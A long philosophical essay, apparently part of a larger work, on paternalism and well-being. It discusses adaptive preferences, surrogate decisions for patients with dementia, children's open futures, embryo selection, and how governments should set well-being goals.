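In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how this kind of reasoning can be used to justify coercion. People want to be their own masters and often feel divided between reason and impulse, so it is natural to call the reasoning part the real self. Someone else may then claim to know what a person's real self wants better than that person does. In the cases Berlin feared most, the claimant identifies the real self with something larger, such as a nation, a class or a church. The claimant can then ignore what people say they want, and bully or torture them in the name of what they "really" want.

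Berlin allowed that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and he did not claim that it is always wrong. He objected to the further claim that they are not being coerced at all because, deep down, they have agreed. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", in which what someone would choose if he were different is treated as what he actually chooses.

Conly largely escapes this criticism, because she admits that a smoking ban takes liberty away and argues that the exchange is worth it, which a smoker can dispute. Berlin's criticism applies more closely to Ben-Moshe, who writes that the true or ideal self has the "conclusive" authority to approve of an intervention. If a self that doctors have identified for Mr R. has already approved, then his protests are only evidence of how far he has strayed from it. Ben-Moshe guards against this by requiring that Mr R. be able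 to recognise that self's values by deliberating, but the safeguard works only if someone eventually asks him and accepts his answer.

Berlin's critics can fairly point out that correcting any mistake means appealing to what someone would want if he were slightly different. The friend who takes away the dish with nuts makes this appeal too, but she will tell the woman about the nuts as soon as she can, and give the plate back if the woman still wants it. People who speak for someone's real self become dangerous when they no longer treat anything the actual person says as evidence that they are wrong.

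### Wants shaped by deprivation

Berlin also saw a danger in defining freedom as only the ability to do what one wants, since a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting what he denies them. Well-being raises the same problem, because a helper who may correct only people's means, not their goals, has nothing to offer someone who has learned to want very little.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster gave the name *adaptive* to preferences like that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Such preferences form without the person's noticing, because it is uncomfortable to go on wanting what one cannot have. Elster distinguishes them from the desires of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less, or of someone who has tried two ways of life and learned which suits him. The difference can show when the options change.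 The fox will probably want the grapes again if somebody lowers the branch, but a man who left the city because he had come to hate it will not go back just because rents have fallen.

But the origin of a preference is a poor guide to its value. A student rejected by every medical school may decide that medicine is overrated, train as a nurse and love it. Her opinion of medicine began as sour grapes, but it would be absurd to tell her that nursing is not good for her. Elster's account also barely covers people who never wanted an option because nobody told them it existed.

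In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in rural Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until they learned from a government programme how other people lived. Nussbaum thinks governments should secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's surroundings, rather than take such contentment as their guide. She would give adults the opportunity to be healthy without forcing them to use it, so a woman who has enough food may still fast. As Conly notes, Nussbaum wants the state to make a good life easier to achieve without forcing one on anybody.

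Nussbaum's list relies on an objective judgement that some conditions are bad even for people who accept them. Conly rejects such judgements, partly because they remind her of people who claimed that slaves were better off enslaved. But subjectivism has trouble with slavery too, since a slave who has lost all hope of freedom might sincerely want nothing more than a kinder master. A subjectivist can reply that the slave would want freedom if he knew what it was like, but this reply relies on an idealised self, with the difficulties that involves. In such extreme cases, an objectivist's claim that the slave's life is missing something seems more secure than any prediction of what he would want.

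Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is wary of treating people who seem to have accepted their deprivation as if they could not think for themselves. She would question a preference if it is incompatible with a basic level of flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and probably would not have formed in better ones. Meeting these conditions does not imply that the person lacks autonomy. Many women in this position are making the best of bad options, and they may accept deprivation in one part of life while fiercely resisting it in another.

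A woman may eat last and least in her household because she believes that women need less food than men, or because she has come to think that her own hunger does not matter. Or she may know that she is undernourished, but eat little because her husband's family would throw her out if she ate more. Telling her about nutrition could help in the first case, but it would be insulting in the third, where she needs somewhere else to live or an income of her own. An aid worker who insisted that she eat more while her circumstances stayed the same could make her life worse.

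For this reason, Khader wants anyone who is suspicious of a person's preference to talk with the person rather than stop listening to her. An aid worker can doubt that the woman's apparent contentment shows she has enough to eat, and still treat her account of her situation as the best evidence of why she eats so little. He can also improve her options before he tries to change her mind. If she starts eating more once she has money and a safe place to go, she wanted the food all along, or at least came to want it without anyone forcing her. If she still fasts two days a week because of her religion, he has much less reason to think that she fasts because she is poor.

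## Deciding for people who cannot judge for themselves

Bob can refuse his feeding tube, and his refusal settles the matter. Carl needs the same tube but is too confused to decide, so somebody else has to set a goal for his treatment. Leaving him without the tube would also be a decision. Young children and many people with dementia or severe intellectual disabilities are in a similar position, and the people who set goals for them need to know which goals they may set.

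### The usual order of standards

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, sets out the order that prevails in medical ethics and especially in law:

1. If the patient left an *advance directive*, meaning instructions she gave while she was competent, follow it.
2. If she left none, use *substituted judgement*, which means working out from her past decisions and values what she would have chosen in the present circumstances.
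3. If nobody knows enough about her values, or she has never been competent, do what is in her *best interests*.

This order is based on the view that respect for a patient's autonomy takes priority over concern for her good. If doctors must defer to a competent woman about her own surgery, they should come as close as they can to deferring to her when she is unconscious.

It is less obvious why a guess about what an unconscious patient would choose should have the authority of her own choice. She is not governing her life while unconscious, and relatives guess wrongly about a third of the time. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses Daniel Brudney's suggestion that authenticity is what matters, which he thinks is part of a person's good. On this view, a patient's life goes better if it continues, or ends, in keeping with what she cared about, so substituted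 judgement is one way of finding out what is best for her. English law comes close to this. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a valid refusal made in advance binds doctors. Otherwise, they must act in the patient's best interests, and they must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values when working out what those are.

A patient's best interests can depend on what she cares about, not just on what a reasonable stranger would want. Jaworska points out that a child, or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, may be unable to follow the medical details and yet love painting or dancing. If only one treatment would let her keep dancing, her surrogate should take that into account. Her wishes do not settle the matter, because she may not realise that something she wants would ruin everything else she cares about. Carl's objection to the tube has a similar role. In Groll's terms,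 it can be substantially decisive but not structurally decisive, so his doctor should weigh it seriously but may conclude that other considerations outweigh it.

### Margo's two sets of interests

A patient with dementia may stop caring about the wishes she recorded when she was well. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who often visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. She enjoyed music, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and painting much the same picture over and over. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. She might, for example, now have pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

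Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential* interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They lapse when the experience is no longer possible, so there is no point in giving dolls to a woman who enjoyed them only as a child. *Critical* interests are in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks that Margo still has the critical interests she formed when she could judge her life as a whole, including her interest in not ending it in a state she considered degrading. He concludes that the doctors should follow her directive, for the sake of both her autonomy and her good.

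This conclusion is surprising from Dworkin, who thinks that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it, because Margo does not now endorse dying of pneumonia. He answers that she no longer has a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view still applies.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can affect only the rest of Margo's life, not her past. She thinks a patient's interests depend on the patient's present capacities, and that doctors may set a directive aside if the patient's life still offers reasonable pleasure and satisfaction. She calls it "nonsense" to say that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Dresser also observes that people who sign directives may be wrong about what life with dementia will be like. This is probably her best argument, given how badly emergency staff predicted life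 after a spinal injury.

Jaworska thinks Dworkin confuses the ability to value things with the ability to act effectively on those values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may love her family and believe in helping others, but have such a poor short-term memory that she cannot work out how to act on these values. Her surrogate can work this out for her. In Jaworska's view, a patient's present interests have authority for as long as she can value things, even if she once wanted to die rather than lose her independence. Jaworska later lowered the threshold to the ability to care about something in a sustained way.

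She has also argued that a patient below this threshold may have a stronger claim than her earlier self, because a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient's interest in surviving is vital. But Jeff McMahan thinks the interests of the earlier, rational self should usually prevail because they belong to the longer and more unified part of the life, and he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on. That doubt is hard to share in Margo's case. Her doctors have good reason to give her the antibiotics if she really enjoys her days as much as the student thought, though they would have less reason if she spent most of her time frightened.

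### Values that a person never gave up

Arguments about life and death seem to force a choice between the old Margo and the new one. Andrew Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2024) considers smaller decisions. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's, is fairly content in a care home, but he walks around half-dressed and has little privacy in his room. The staff do nothing about this because he does not seem to mind. His children know that propriety and privacy used to be essential to his idea of a dignified life. Ms Bell, who also has dementia, has been happily giving family heirlooms to her neighbours, though keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her.

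Franklin-Hall thinks that Jaworska's threshold gives odd results in such cases. Suppose Ms Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 but still cares about other things. By 88 she cares about nothing. According to Jaworska, her old wish has no bearing on her good at 85 but matters again at 88. Someone looking after her interests at 85 would then seem to have a reason to set the heirlooms aside for later, which is absurd. It would make more sense if whether the heirlooms matter to Ms Bell's good depended on her relation to that particular value.

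Franklin-Hall proposes that a person's present values normally replace her old ones because she has revised them and can answer for the change. Don wanted to remain a bachelor and is now a delighted husband and father. He can still see what appealed to him about having no family responsibilities, so it makes sense to ask him why he changed his mind. Asking Mr Amato the same about privacy makes no sense if he can no longer understand or feel what it meant to him. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that a patient like this "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The values a person lost in this way still count towards her good, but so does whatever she cares about now. When the two conflict, one should imagine the person just before the illness, watching her present self with sympathy and about to take her place, and ask what she would want.

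This works well for Mr Amato, because the staff can close his door and help him dress without depriving him of much. Ms Bell's case involves a real conflict, but her daughter might put away the few most important heirlooms and let her give away the rest. Margo's case remains difficult. Her earlier self might be won over by her obvious enjoyment or might be appalled, and her family would have to guess which. Franklin-Hall allows them to discount a former value that depended on a false prediction about dementia, and many directives like Margo's probably depend on one.

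In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins argues against using a patient's past desires to determine what is good for them now. As Franklin-Hall describes her view, nothing can directly benefit a person at a given time unless she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. He tests this with the story of Jay, who abandoned his family and has written to his daughter Kate to apologise. Kate rings to forgive him, which is what he most wanted, but by then he is so ill that her message only annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. On Hawkins's view, her forgiveness does not benefit him. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had not felt so wretched. He thinks it is then only "a short step" to asking what Mr Amato would think if he were well. The step is longer than that, because Jay still cares about his daughter's forgiveness and is too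 ill to feel it, whereas Mr Amato may no longer care about privacy at all.

### Whether care requires acceptance

When a person has been dependent all her life, others have no earlier, competent wishes of hers to follow. In a 2016 interview with Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another’s actions as care*, the philosopher Eva Kittay describes an episode involving her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get Sesha to do the exercises her therapist had recommended, but Sesha took no notice. Peggy followed her eyes and realised that she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay thinks that good care means adopting the other person's perspective, as Peggy did.

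Kittay (2014), in *The Completion of Care*, treats "care" as an achievement verb, like "cure". A doctor has not cured a patient unless the patient gets well. Similarly, Kittay thinks that a carer has not cared for someone, in the full moral sense, unless that person accepts the carer's actions as care. The acceptance need not be verbal, and an unconscious patient's body can accept care on the patient's behalf. But someone who is aware of what is happening must endorse it in some way. Parents often assume that their children will thank them later. If the children never do, Kittay says, perhaps what the parents did was not care.

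Kittay's proposal is meant to separate care from paternalism, since help that a person does not endorse would not count as care. However, people can benefit from help without ever recognising it. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, gives the example of a patient whose doctors cure her pneumonia while she is in a coma. Bennett also thinks Kittay confuses care with good care, and so leaves no room for care that partly succeeds. A man with a severe intellectual disability may fight his dentist at every visit and never understand why he has to go, but the people who have his abscess treated still seem to be caring for him.

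In *Does Care Need Completing*, Engster (2026) argues that Kittay's standard does not reliably distinguish good care from bad or effectively protect people against paternalistic abuse. It could fail to protect them because a carer who controls someone's life for years can teach her to be grateful for very little. If she cannot speak, the carer also decides whether a smile meant yes. Engster prefers an objective standard based on Stephen Darwall's view that what is good for a person is what someone who cares about her ought to want for her sake. Engster adds that carers should be attentive, responsive and respectful.

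His standard can explain why the man should see a dentist. Applied carelessly, it would also have justified Peggy in insisting on the exercises, which were presumably good for Sesha. This is why the requirement to be responsive matters. If Sesha turns away from the exercises every day, that is strong evidence that they are a bad way to help her, and Peggy should look for a kind of movement Sesha enjoys. The man has no pleasant alternative to the dentist, and an untreated abscess would hurt far more than the visit.

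### A child's open future

Most children will one day be able to judge for themselves, and in 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that this limits what anyone may do to them now. He thought children hold the autonomy rights of adults "in trust". A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future. In one passage he wrote that children should grow up with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible".

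Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, shows that this right cannot literally require parents to keep every option open. Graeme refuses to have his baby daughter baptised into a sect that accepts only people baptised as infants, so she will never be able to join. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. Each parent has closed an option permanently or made it much harder to take up, but neither seems to have violated the child's rights. Every upbringing does this, if only because afternoons spent on the violin cannot be spent on football. Even a strict religious childhood opens a life that few outsiders manage to enter, so it does not simply offer fewer of the options available elsewhere.

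Having the most options is also a contested ideal. Counting options requires deciding which ones matter, since forty brands of cereal do not make up for the loss of a religion. Sparrow (2012), in *A Child's Right to a Decent Future*, adds that parents sometimes have good reason to make dangerous, corrupting or meaningless projects harder to pursue. He thinks a child has a right to a reasonable range of opportunities for a flourishing life, but admits that people in multicultural societies will disagree about what flourishing is. Appeals to openness do not avoid such disagreements. According to *Beyond an Open Future* (2017), both supporters and opponents of enhancing children's cognitive abilities claim that their position keeps the child's future open.

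Millum rejects both Feinberg's arguments and the most demanding version of his conclusion. He points out that it would be wrong to amputate a baby's legs even if she were never going to walk. He also thinks that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, Bailu may use it today even if Amitabh would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no decisions to respect. This second argument doesn't account for the fact that a trustee who spends a child's inheritance wrongs the adult she will become, although she has not yet decided anything about the money.

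Millum (2025) concludes in *No right to an open future* that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights can justify whatever is sound in claims to such a right. He may be right that there is no separate right, but Feinberg's idea still draws attention to how easily a child, once grown, could undo her parents' decisions. She can take up or give up religion at thirty, but she cannot reverse a sterilisation, so her parents would need far stronger reasons to have her sterilised.

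### Choosing who will be born

Parents who use IVF can sometimes choose between embryos after genetic testing. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of *procreative beneficence*, under which parents should select the child who can expect the best life. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) argue that prospective parents have "a significant moral reason" to choose whichever child is likely to have the greatest well-being. They give no special status to being normal, and count a condition as a disability only if it tends to make life worse for the person who has it, in her circumstances.

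The University of Oxford's *Procreative Beneficence* summarises Savulescu's reply to the worry that nobody knows what the best life is. He argues that traits such as memory and empathy are "all-purpose means", useful for whatever plans the child turns out to have. The argument does not cover traits that make one good life easier and another harder. If neither of two lives is better, as with the lawyer and the clarinettist, the principle can at most give parents a reason to avoid embryos whose prospects are clearly worse than others', such as those with a painful fatal disease.

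Sparrow argues that each of the main theories of well-being leads to bad choices when parents select which child to have. Hedonists should choose a child whose brain chemistry would keep her in a permanent pleasant haze. Desire theorists should welcome a child with a mild compulsion to wash her hands every five minutes, because she could satisfy it all day. Objective-list theorists might choose a child suited to science because they value knowledge, but she might want friendship most and be bad at it. Since women live longer on average, parents might also have a reason to always choose a girl.

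In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) also accuses Savulescu of confusing a reason to choose the best child with an obligation to do so. Even excellent parents do not do everything that would be best for their children. The later wording, "a significant reason", partly answers this complaint, because other reasons can outweigh a significant one. Sparrow's more troubling objection is that the principle would make parents complicit in racism and homophobia. For instance, if other people's prejudice will make a gay child's life harder, the principle gives parents a reason to select a straight one.

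The principle also cannot be defended as a way of benefiting the child. If the parents had chosen a different embryo, they would have had a different child, so their choice did not make this child better off. For the same reason, it is hard for her to complain that they harmed her.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas objects to parents designing a child's genes, on grounds that do not depend on harm. He fears that the child could no longer see herself as the sole author of her own life, or as her parents' equal. A girl whose parents push her towards the piano can argue with them and eventually refuse to play, but she cannot argue with a decision they made about her genome before she was born.

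Defenders of enhancement reply that parents already shape their children through diet and schooling, which may have the same effects. A small child can hardly argue with her parents about those either, and a gene for musical ability would not force anyone to play. Habermas's objection is also stronger against altering an embryo than against selecting one, because selection changes no trait of the child who is born. Mianna Lotz, in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), found no consensus on whether selection could threaten a future child's autonomy. Much of what Habermas fears seems to come from parents' expectations, which can be oppressive without any genetic technology.

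### Shaping what someone will value

People can be paternalistic towards someone who has no view of the matter, so parents who influence what their child will come to value can be acting paternalistically even though they do not override any existing will. Groll imagines Sabina secretly paying off her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she is not acting against his will, but he would be very upset to find out. Sabina is surely being paternalistic, partly because she could have asked him. Prospective parents have a better defence than Sabina because they cannot ask an embryo.

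Parents of young children also have no neutral option. Millum says that parents who refused to teach a child any values would be failing in their responsibility for her moral education. He adds that even adults have no right to have others leave their preferences alone. You may put someone off whisky by telling him that it increases his risk of cancer, but you may not hypnotise him without his consent. Likewise, parents wrong a child if they brainwash her so thoroughly that she cannot think for herself. The values themselves matter too, since a father who brings his son up to be a racist does wrong even if he uses only example and conversation.

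Suppose, though, that a couple want a daughter who will be perfectly content as a domestic servant, and get one by choosing the right embryo and giving her the right upbringing. At thirty she loves her life and thanks them for it. Bob may never forgive his surgeon for operating, but these parents have made sure that their daughter will approve. Her gratitude is therefore even weaker evidence that they chose well than the reluctant violinist's was.

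Shaping someone's values is therefore in one respect harder to justify than overruling them, even when it is not paternalistic. The parents need a reason that does not depend on the attitudes they intend to create. An objectivist can ask whether a servant's life leaves too many of their daughter's abilities unused. A subjectivist has more trouble finding fault with that life, because the daughter can have everything she wants.

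Franklin-Hall developed his idea of being answerable for one's values for dementia, but it suggests a further condition here. The daughter's contentment is more truly her own if she understands why other people value other lives and is able to give hers up. If she went to a good school, has savings and has lived among people with different ambitions, her decision to stay is some evidence that the life suits her. Her decision is very little evidence if her parents brought her up never to wonder about other ways of living.

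## Setting public goals for other people's well-being

Unlike parents, who set goals for a child they know, governments set goals for millions of strangers who disagree about what a good life is. Since 2011, British statisticians have regularly asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, and New Zealand's government presented a "wellbeing budget" in 2019. Officials must decide what to count as well-being before they can promote it or tell whether it has risen.

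Policymakers may sometimes be able to manage without a general definition of well-being. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks the term means different things in different contexts, so people who work with children and people who care for the dying can each use an account that suits their work. Gil Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, accepts that a health minister can usually get by this way. But if one of the government's aims is to improve people's lives, whoever divides the national budget between health, education and defence has to compare how each affects those lives overall.

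### Pragmatic subjectivism

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that governments should take their standard of well-being from the people they are trying to help. They called this view *pragmatic subjectivism* in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012) and published a revised version in 2015. They argue that respect for persons requires a government to be able to justify its well-being policies from the point of view of the intended beneficiaries. If a government promoted pleasure because its ministers were hedonists, it could not justify this to a citizen who thinks that excellence is what makes a life good. A government of Aristotelians would have the same problem with a hedonist. Haybron and Tiberius conclude that well-being policy may not assume any theory of well-being, subjectivist or objectivist. It should promote whatever the beneficiaries see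 as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

This leaves open which of a person's attitudes governments should consult. Mere preferences are too unstable, since many people will take cake or fruit depending on which is nearer. Values are more stable, but people also value things they do not see as part of their own good, such as the survival of a rare orchid. Haybron and Tiberius therefore tell governments to consult *personal welfare values*, those a person sees as bearing on her own well-being.

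The view is pragmatic because it concerns what governments should do, not what well-being is. An official may privately be an objectivist and still hold that public policy should follow what people value. Haybron and Tiberius also argue that even experts may well be wrong about the nature of well-being, whereas people's welfare values, in a phrase Hersch quotes, "tend not to be radically mistaken". They would include people's reports of their own happiness and satisfaction among the headline measures, because so many people care deeply about both. They admit that there is no canonical way to find out what someone values, and that there will often be no definite answer.

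### Whether policy can do without a theory

Hersch argues that no account can cover well-being as a whole and give useful guidance without relying on a theory of what well-being is. Daniel Hausman tries to avoid such a theory by treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, judge competently and are aiming at their own good. Hersch replies that similar common-sense assumptions would justify relying on reported happiness instead, and the two measures can favour different policies. If people keep choosing bigger houses with longer commutes and then report being less happy, Hausman's account does not settle whether the government should build the houses.

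Hersch presents a dilemma for pragmatic subjectivism. On all the main theories of well-being, governments should promote health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. A government that did only this could use any of the theories, so it would not need to consult anyone's welfare values. A government that goes further has to work out which of a person's values are welfare values, and it needs some reason to think they are a good guide to her well-being. Hersch says that without a theory of well-being, nobody can judge that people's values are mostly right. If the government treats those values as always right, it has adopted subjectivism after all.

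The yardstick objection works well against the argument from knowledge, but it is much weaker against the argument from respect. Bob's doctor accepts his refusal because the decision is his, not because he is usually right. A government could defer to citizens' values for a similar reason, without first checking how often they are mistaken. But Bob's right is a right to refuse, so respect for persons better explains why a government should not impose a standard that people reject than why taxpayers should pay for what each person values.

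Hersch's question about which values are welfare values is harder to answer. Haybron and Tiberius can say that each person should decide this for herself, since a welfare value is by definition one that *she* sees as bearing on her well-being. But many people have never tried to. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argues that people have surprisingly little use for the idea of their own well-being when running their lives. Someone who listens to music does so because he enjoys it, and it would be strange for him to add that a life with enjoyment is a better life. A mother feels her children's losses as her own, but she has no reason to calculate how much she gains from benefiting them. A farmer asked in a survey whether he wants to keep the farm in the family for his own sake, his children's or his late father's may have to invent an answer.

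Hersch thinks a government must draw on theories of well-being but can avoid taking sides between them. He proposes that, for policy purposes, well-being consists of *endorsed veridical experiences*, meaning experiences that the person endorses having and that are of real things. He takes from mental-state theories the idea that only experiences count, from desire theories the idea that the person must endorse them, and from objective-list theories the requirement that what is experienced really happens. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch on television. One loves ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third prefers team sports, so they can all enjoy volleyball.

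The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is. Each of the friends gets everything she asked for, but Hersch's definition excludes anything that one theory counts as good but another rejects. If a wife is happy in her marriage only because she does not know about her husband's affair, the definition does not count that happiness at all, although hedonists count it in full. Objectivists have an even stronger objection, because the endorsement requirement contradicts their view.

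Hersch replies that the definition need not be true, only useful for choosing policies. In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, he argues that agreement is easier to reach in policy than in philosophy because policy involves a narrower range of questions. That is plausible, since hardly any budget decision depends on whether undiscovered adultery harms the person deceived. But it also helps Haybron and Tiberius, because the vague boundary of personal welfare values matters less if difficult cases rarely come up. Hersch is right that a government has to commit to something before it can measure well-being, but it could commit to a view about *whose* standard to use instead of a view about what well-being is.

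### One target for many people

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, they would want different amounts of it, as people did when researchers asked for their ideal levels of happiness and freedom. Suppose three people's ideal levels of some good are 60, 80 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a government sets one level for all of them. Suppose also that each person's loss is the square of the distance between her ideal and the target. If the target is *t* and the mean of the ideals is *m*, then

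average loss = variance of the ideals + (*t* − *m*)².

This holds because each person's distance from the target is her distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, but the cross terms cancel across the group because people's distances from the mean add up to zero.

In this example the mean is 80. With a target of 80, the three losses are 400, 0 and 400, and their average is the variance, about 267. With a target of 100, the losses are 1,600, 400 and 0, and the average is about 667. A government that aimed for the maximum because more seemed better would make the average loss two and a half times as large. But even the best target, 80, misses two of the three people by 20 points each. Better research into the average citizen cannot reduce the average loss below about 267, because the remaining loss comes from the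 differences between people.

These figures depend on the loss function. Squaring makes a miss of 20 points four times as bad as a miss of 10. If the loss were the distance itself, the best target would be the median, not the mean. For ideals of 60, 60 and 100, the mean is about 73, which is nobody's ideal, while the median is 60, which matches two people's ideals and is 40 points below the third's. The function also treats an excess and an equal shortfall as equally bad. If a shortfall were three times as bad, the best target for the original three people would rise from 80 to 88. Finally, the function assumes that a miss of a given size is equally bad for everyone, that people's ideals are known and do not change, and that missing someone's ideal is bad for her, which an objectivist might deny.

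Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone has to live at the target, which is true of a speed limit and roughly true of a school curriculum, but not of a public library. If the government makes 100 available and lets people take as much as they like, all three get their ideal, and the only loss is the cost of providing more than some of them use.

### Supplying means and leaving the ends open

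John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compares people's shares of *primary goods*, which are things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A just society distributes these fairly and lets people decide what to do with them. Amartya Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A man who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than his neighbour to get to work. Sen therefore compares people's *capabilities*, their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being healthy or taking part in social life.

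Scanlon's reason for choosing goals of this kind is that much of a person's well-being consists in achieving her main aims, and a government choosing policies for everyone does not yet know what those aims are. The government could promise to promote well-being, whatever that involves for each person, or it could do as Rawls and Sen propose and provide specific opportunities and forms of help that everyone has reason to want.

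Scanlon thinks one can list these opportunities without defining a good life, because Rawls and Sen are measuring only what social institutions are responsible for. Two people could have the same primary goods or capabilities while one was much happier and more successful than the other. Missing this difference would be a fault if the list were meant to describe the best life, but it is meant to describe only what citizens owe one another.

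Still, no list is equally useful to everyone. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help some ways of life more than others. Money and individual liberty are very useful to someone with private projects, but less so to someone who thinks a good life requires a close community with shared ideals. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is more specific than Rawls's, so it is easier to disagree with. It includes play and living with concern for animals and plants, which many people would leave out. Sen has declined to draw up one fixed list for every purpose, and prefers to let public discussion settle what a list should include.

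A list of means also needs priorities. If a government can afford either a clinic or a school, a list that includes both health and education will not help it choose. Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a minimum level of every capability, which implies that a government should start with people below that minimum, but this does not settle what to do when there is too little money to bring everyone up to it.

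Whoever draws up a list of public goals for well-being has to make some judgements about what matters in human lives, but these are much more modest than a definition of anyone's best state. To include health, a government has to think that people generally have good reason to want the ability to be healthy. It does not have to think that a mountaineer who risks her health is living badly, or decide how much health she should give up to reach a summit.

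### A monument instead of food

A person may care very little about the things on such lists. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this makes the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat. A *subjective* standard of urgency, which ranks people's claims purely by their own preferences, would make the monument the more urgent claim because the man wants it more than the food. Most people would disagree, and Scanlon takes this as evidence that they use an *objective* standard, one that does not rank claims purely by preference.

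The case is awkward for pragmatic subjectivism. If the man thinks of the monument purely as a duty to his god, it is not one of his personal welfare values. But he may well believe that serving his god makes his own life go best. A government that tried to improve his life as he sees it would then have to give the monument priority over food. Haybron and Tiberius could answer that they are explaining what counts as benefiting him, not how much benefit he is entitled to. That is fair, but it means a government cannot derive its spending priorities from people's welfare values.

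Someone might object that an objective standard is itself paternalistic. If the monument matters more to the man than anything else, people who care about him should presumably care about it too. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective standards seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". One promising reason is that nobody else had a say in the man's project. If the strength of his claim depended on how much he wanted something, he could make others owe him more by adopting a more expensive ambition.

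The objection has more force if other people also control what he does with their help. Suppose that his need for food entitles him to £50 a week. If he gets it in cash, he can live on rice and spend the rest on stone for his monument, so other people's view of what is urgent determines how much he gets but not how he lives. If the government gives him groceries instead, for his own good, because it disapproves of monuments, it is trying to correct his priorities.

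Scanlon has since argued that what people owe one another depends on how they are related. Parents have reason to want their children's lives to go as well as possible overall. Strangers owe each other something more limited, such as relief from pain and distress when they can provide it without great sacrifice. A friend may have reason to support someone's career as an artist or a labour organiser, knowing that it will leave that person worse off. If Scanlon is right, a government that owes its citizens only what strangers owe each other can do its duty without deciding which life would be best for any of them. It would need to decide that only if its position were more like a parent's.

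### Perfectionism and neutrality

Political perfectionists think governments may promote certain ways of living because those ways are good. Joseph Raz defends this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by appealing to the value of autonomy. He thinks an autonomous life requires a range of worthwhile options, and that people cannot create most of these on their own. Nobody can be an orchestral musician without orchestras, or marry in a society without the institution of marriage. If a government refuses to consider which options are worth having, valuable ones may disappear.

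Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so the state has no reason to preserve worthless options for the sake of choice. He is still wary of coercion, because prison takes away good options along with bad ones, and he prefers subsidies and taxes. Steven Wall, in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998), likewise gives autonomy a central place. He argues that no sound principle requires people to set aside their views about the good life when they make political decisions.

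Neutralists think that people should set those views aside. They usually mean that the state should be neutral in its *reasons*, since every policy will help some ways of life more than others. Their best argument starts from the state's use of force. A citizen can ignore a neighbour who thinks opera is better than football, but she cannot refuse to pay the tax that subsidises the opera house. Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people living in freedom will always disagree about religion and the good life, even when they reason well. He thought that state power belongs to all of them, so on the most basic questions they should use it only for reasons that others could reasonably accept. "Opera is part of the best life" is not such a reason. But Rawls was mainly concerned with constitutional matters and basic justice, so his principle might still allow an ordinary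 vote to fund an opera house.

Perfectionists reply that people disagree about justice as much as about the good life, yet nobody concludes that governments should be neutral about justice. This is a serious objection if neutralists rely only on disagreement. But people need common rules about property and punishment to live together, and they can easily do so without settling whether opera is better than football.

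Raz's argument about options is harder to dismiss. A neutralist can support orchestras and parks because many citizens want them, and so reach most of Raz's conclusions without ranking anyone's way of life. Raz and the neutralist disagree about valuable options that few people now want, such as a dying craft or a difficult kind of music. A perfectionist may preserve these for people who would come to love them. A neutralist has to say that future citizens are entitled to a wide choice, but then needs a way to decide which options to preserve without asking how good they are.

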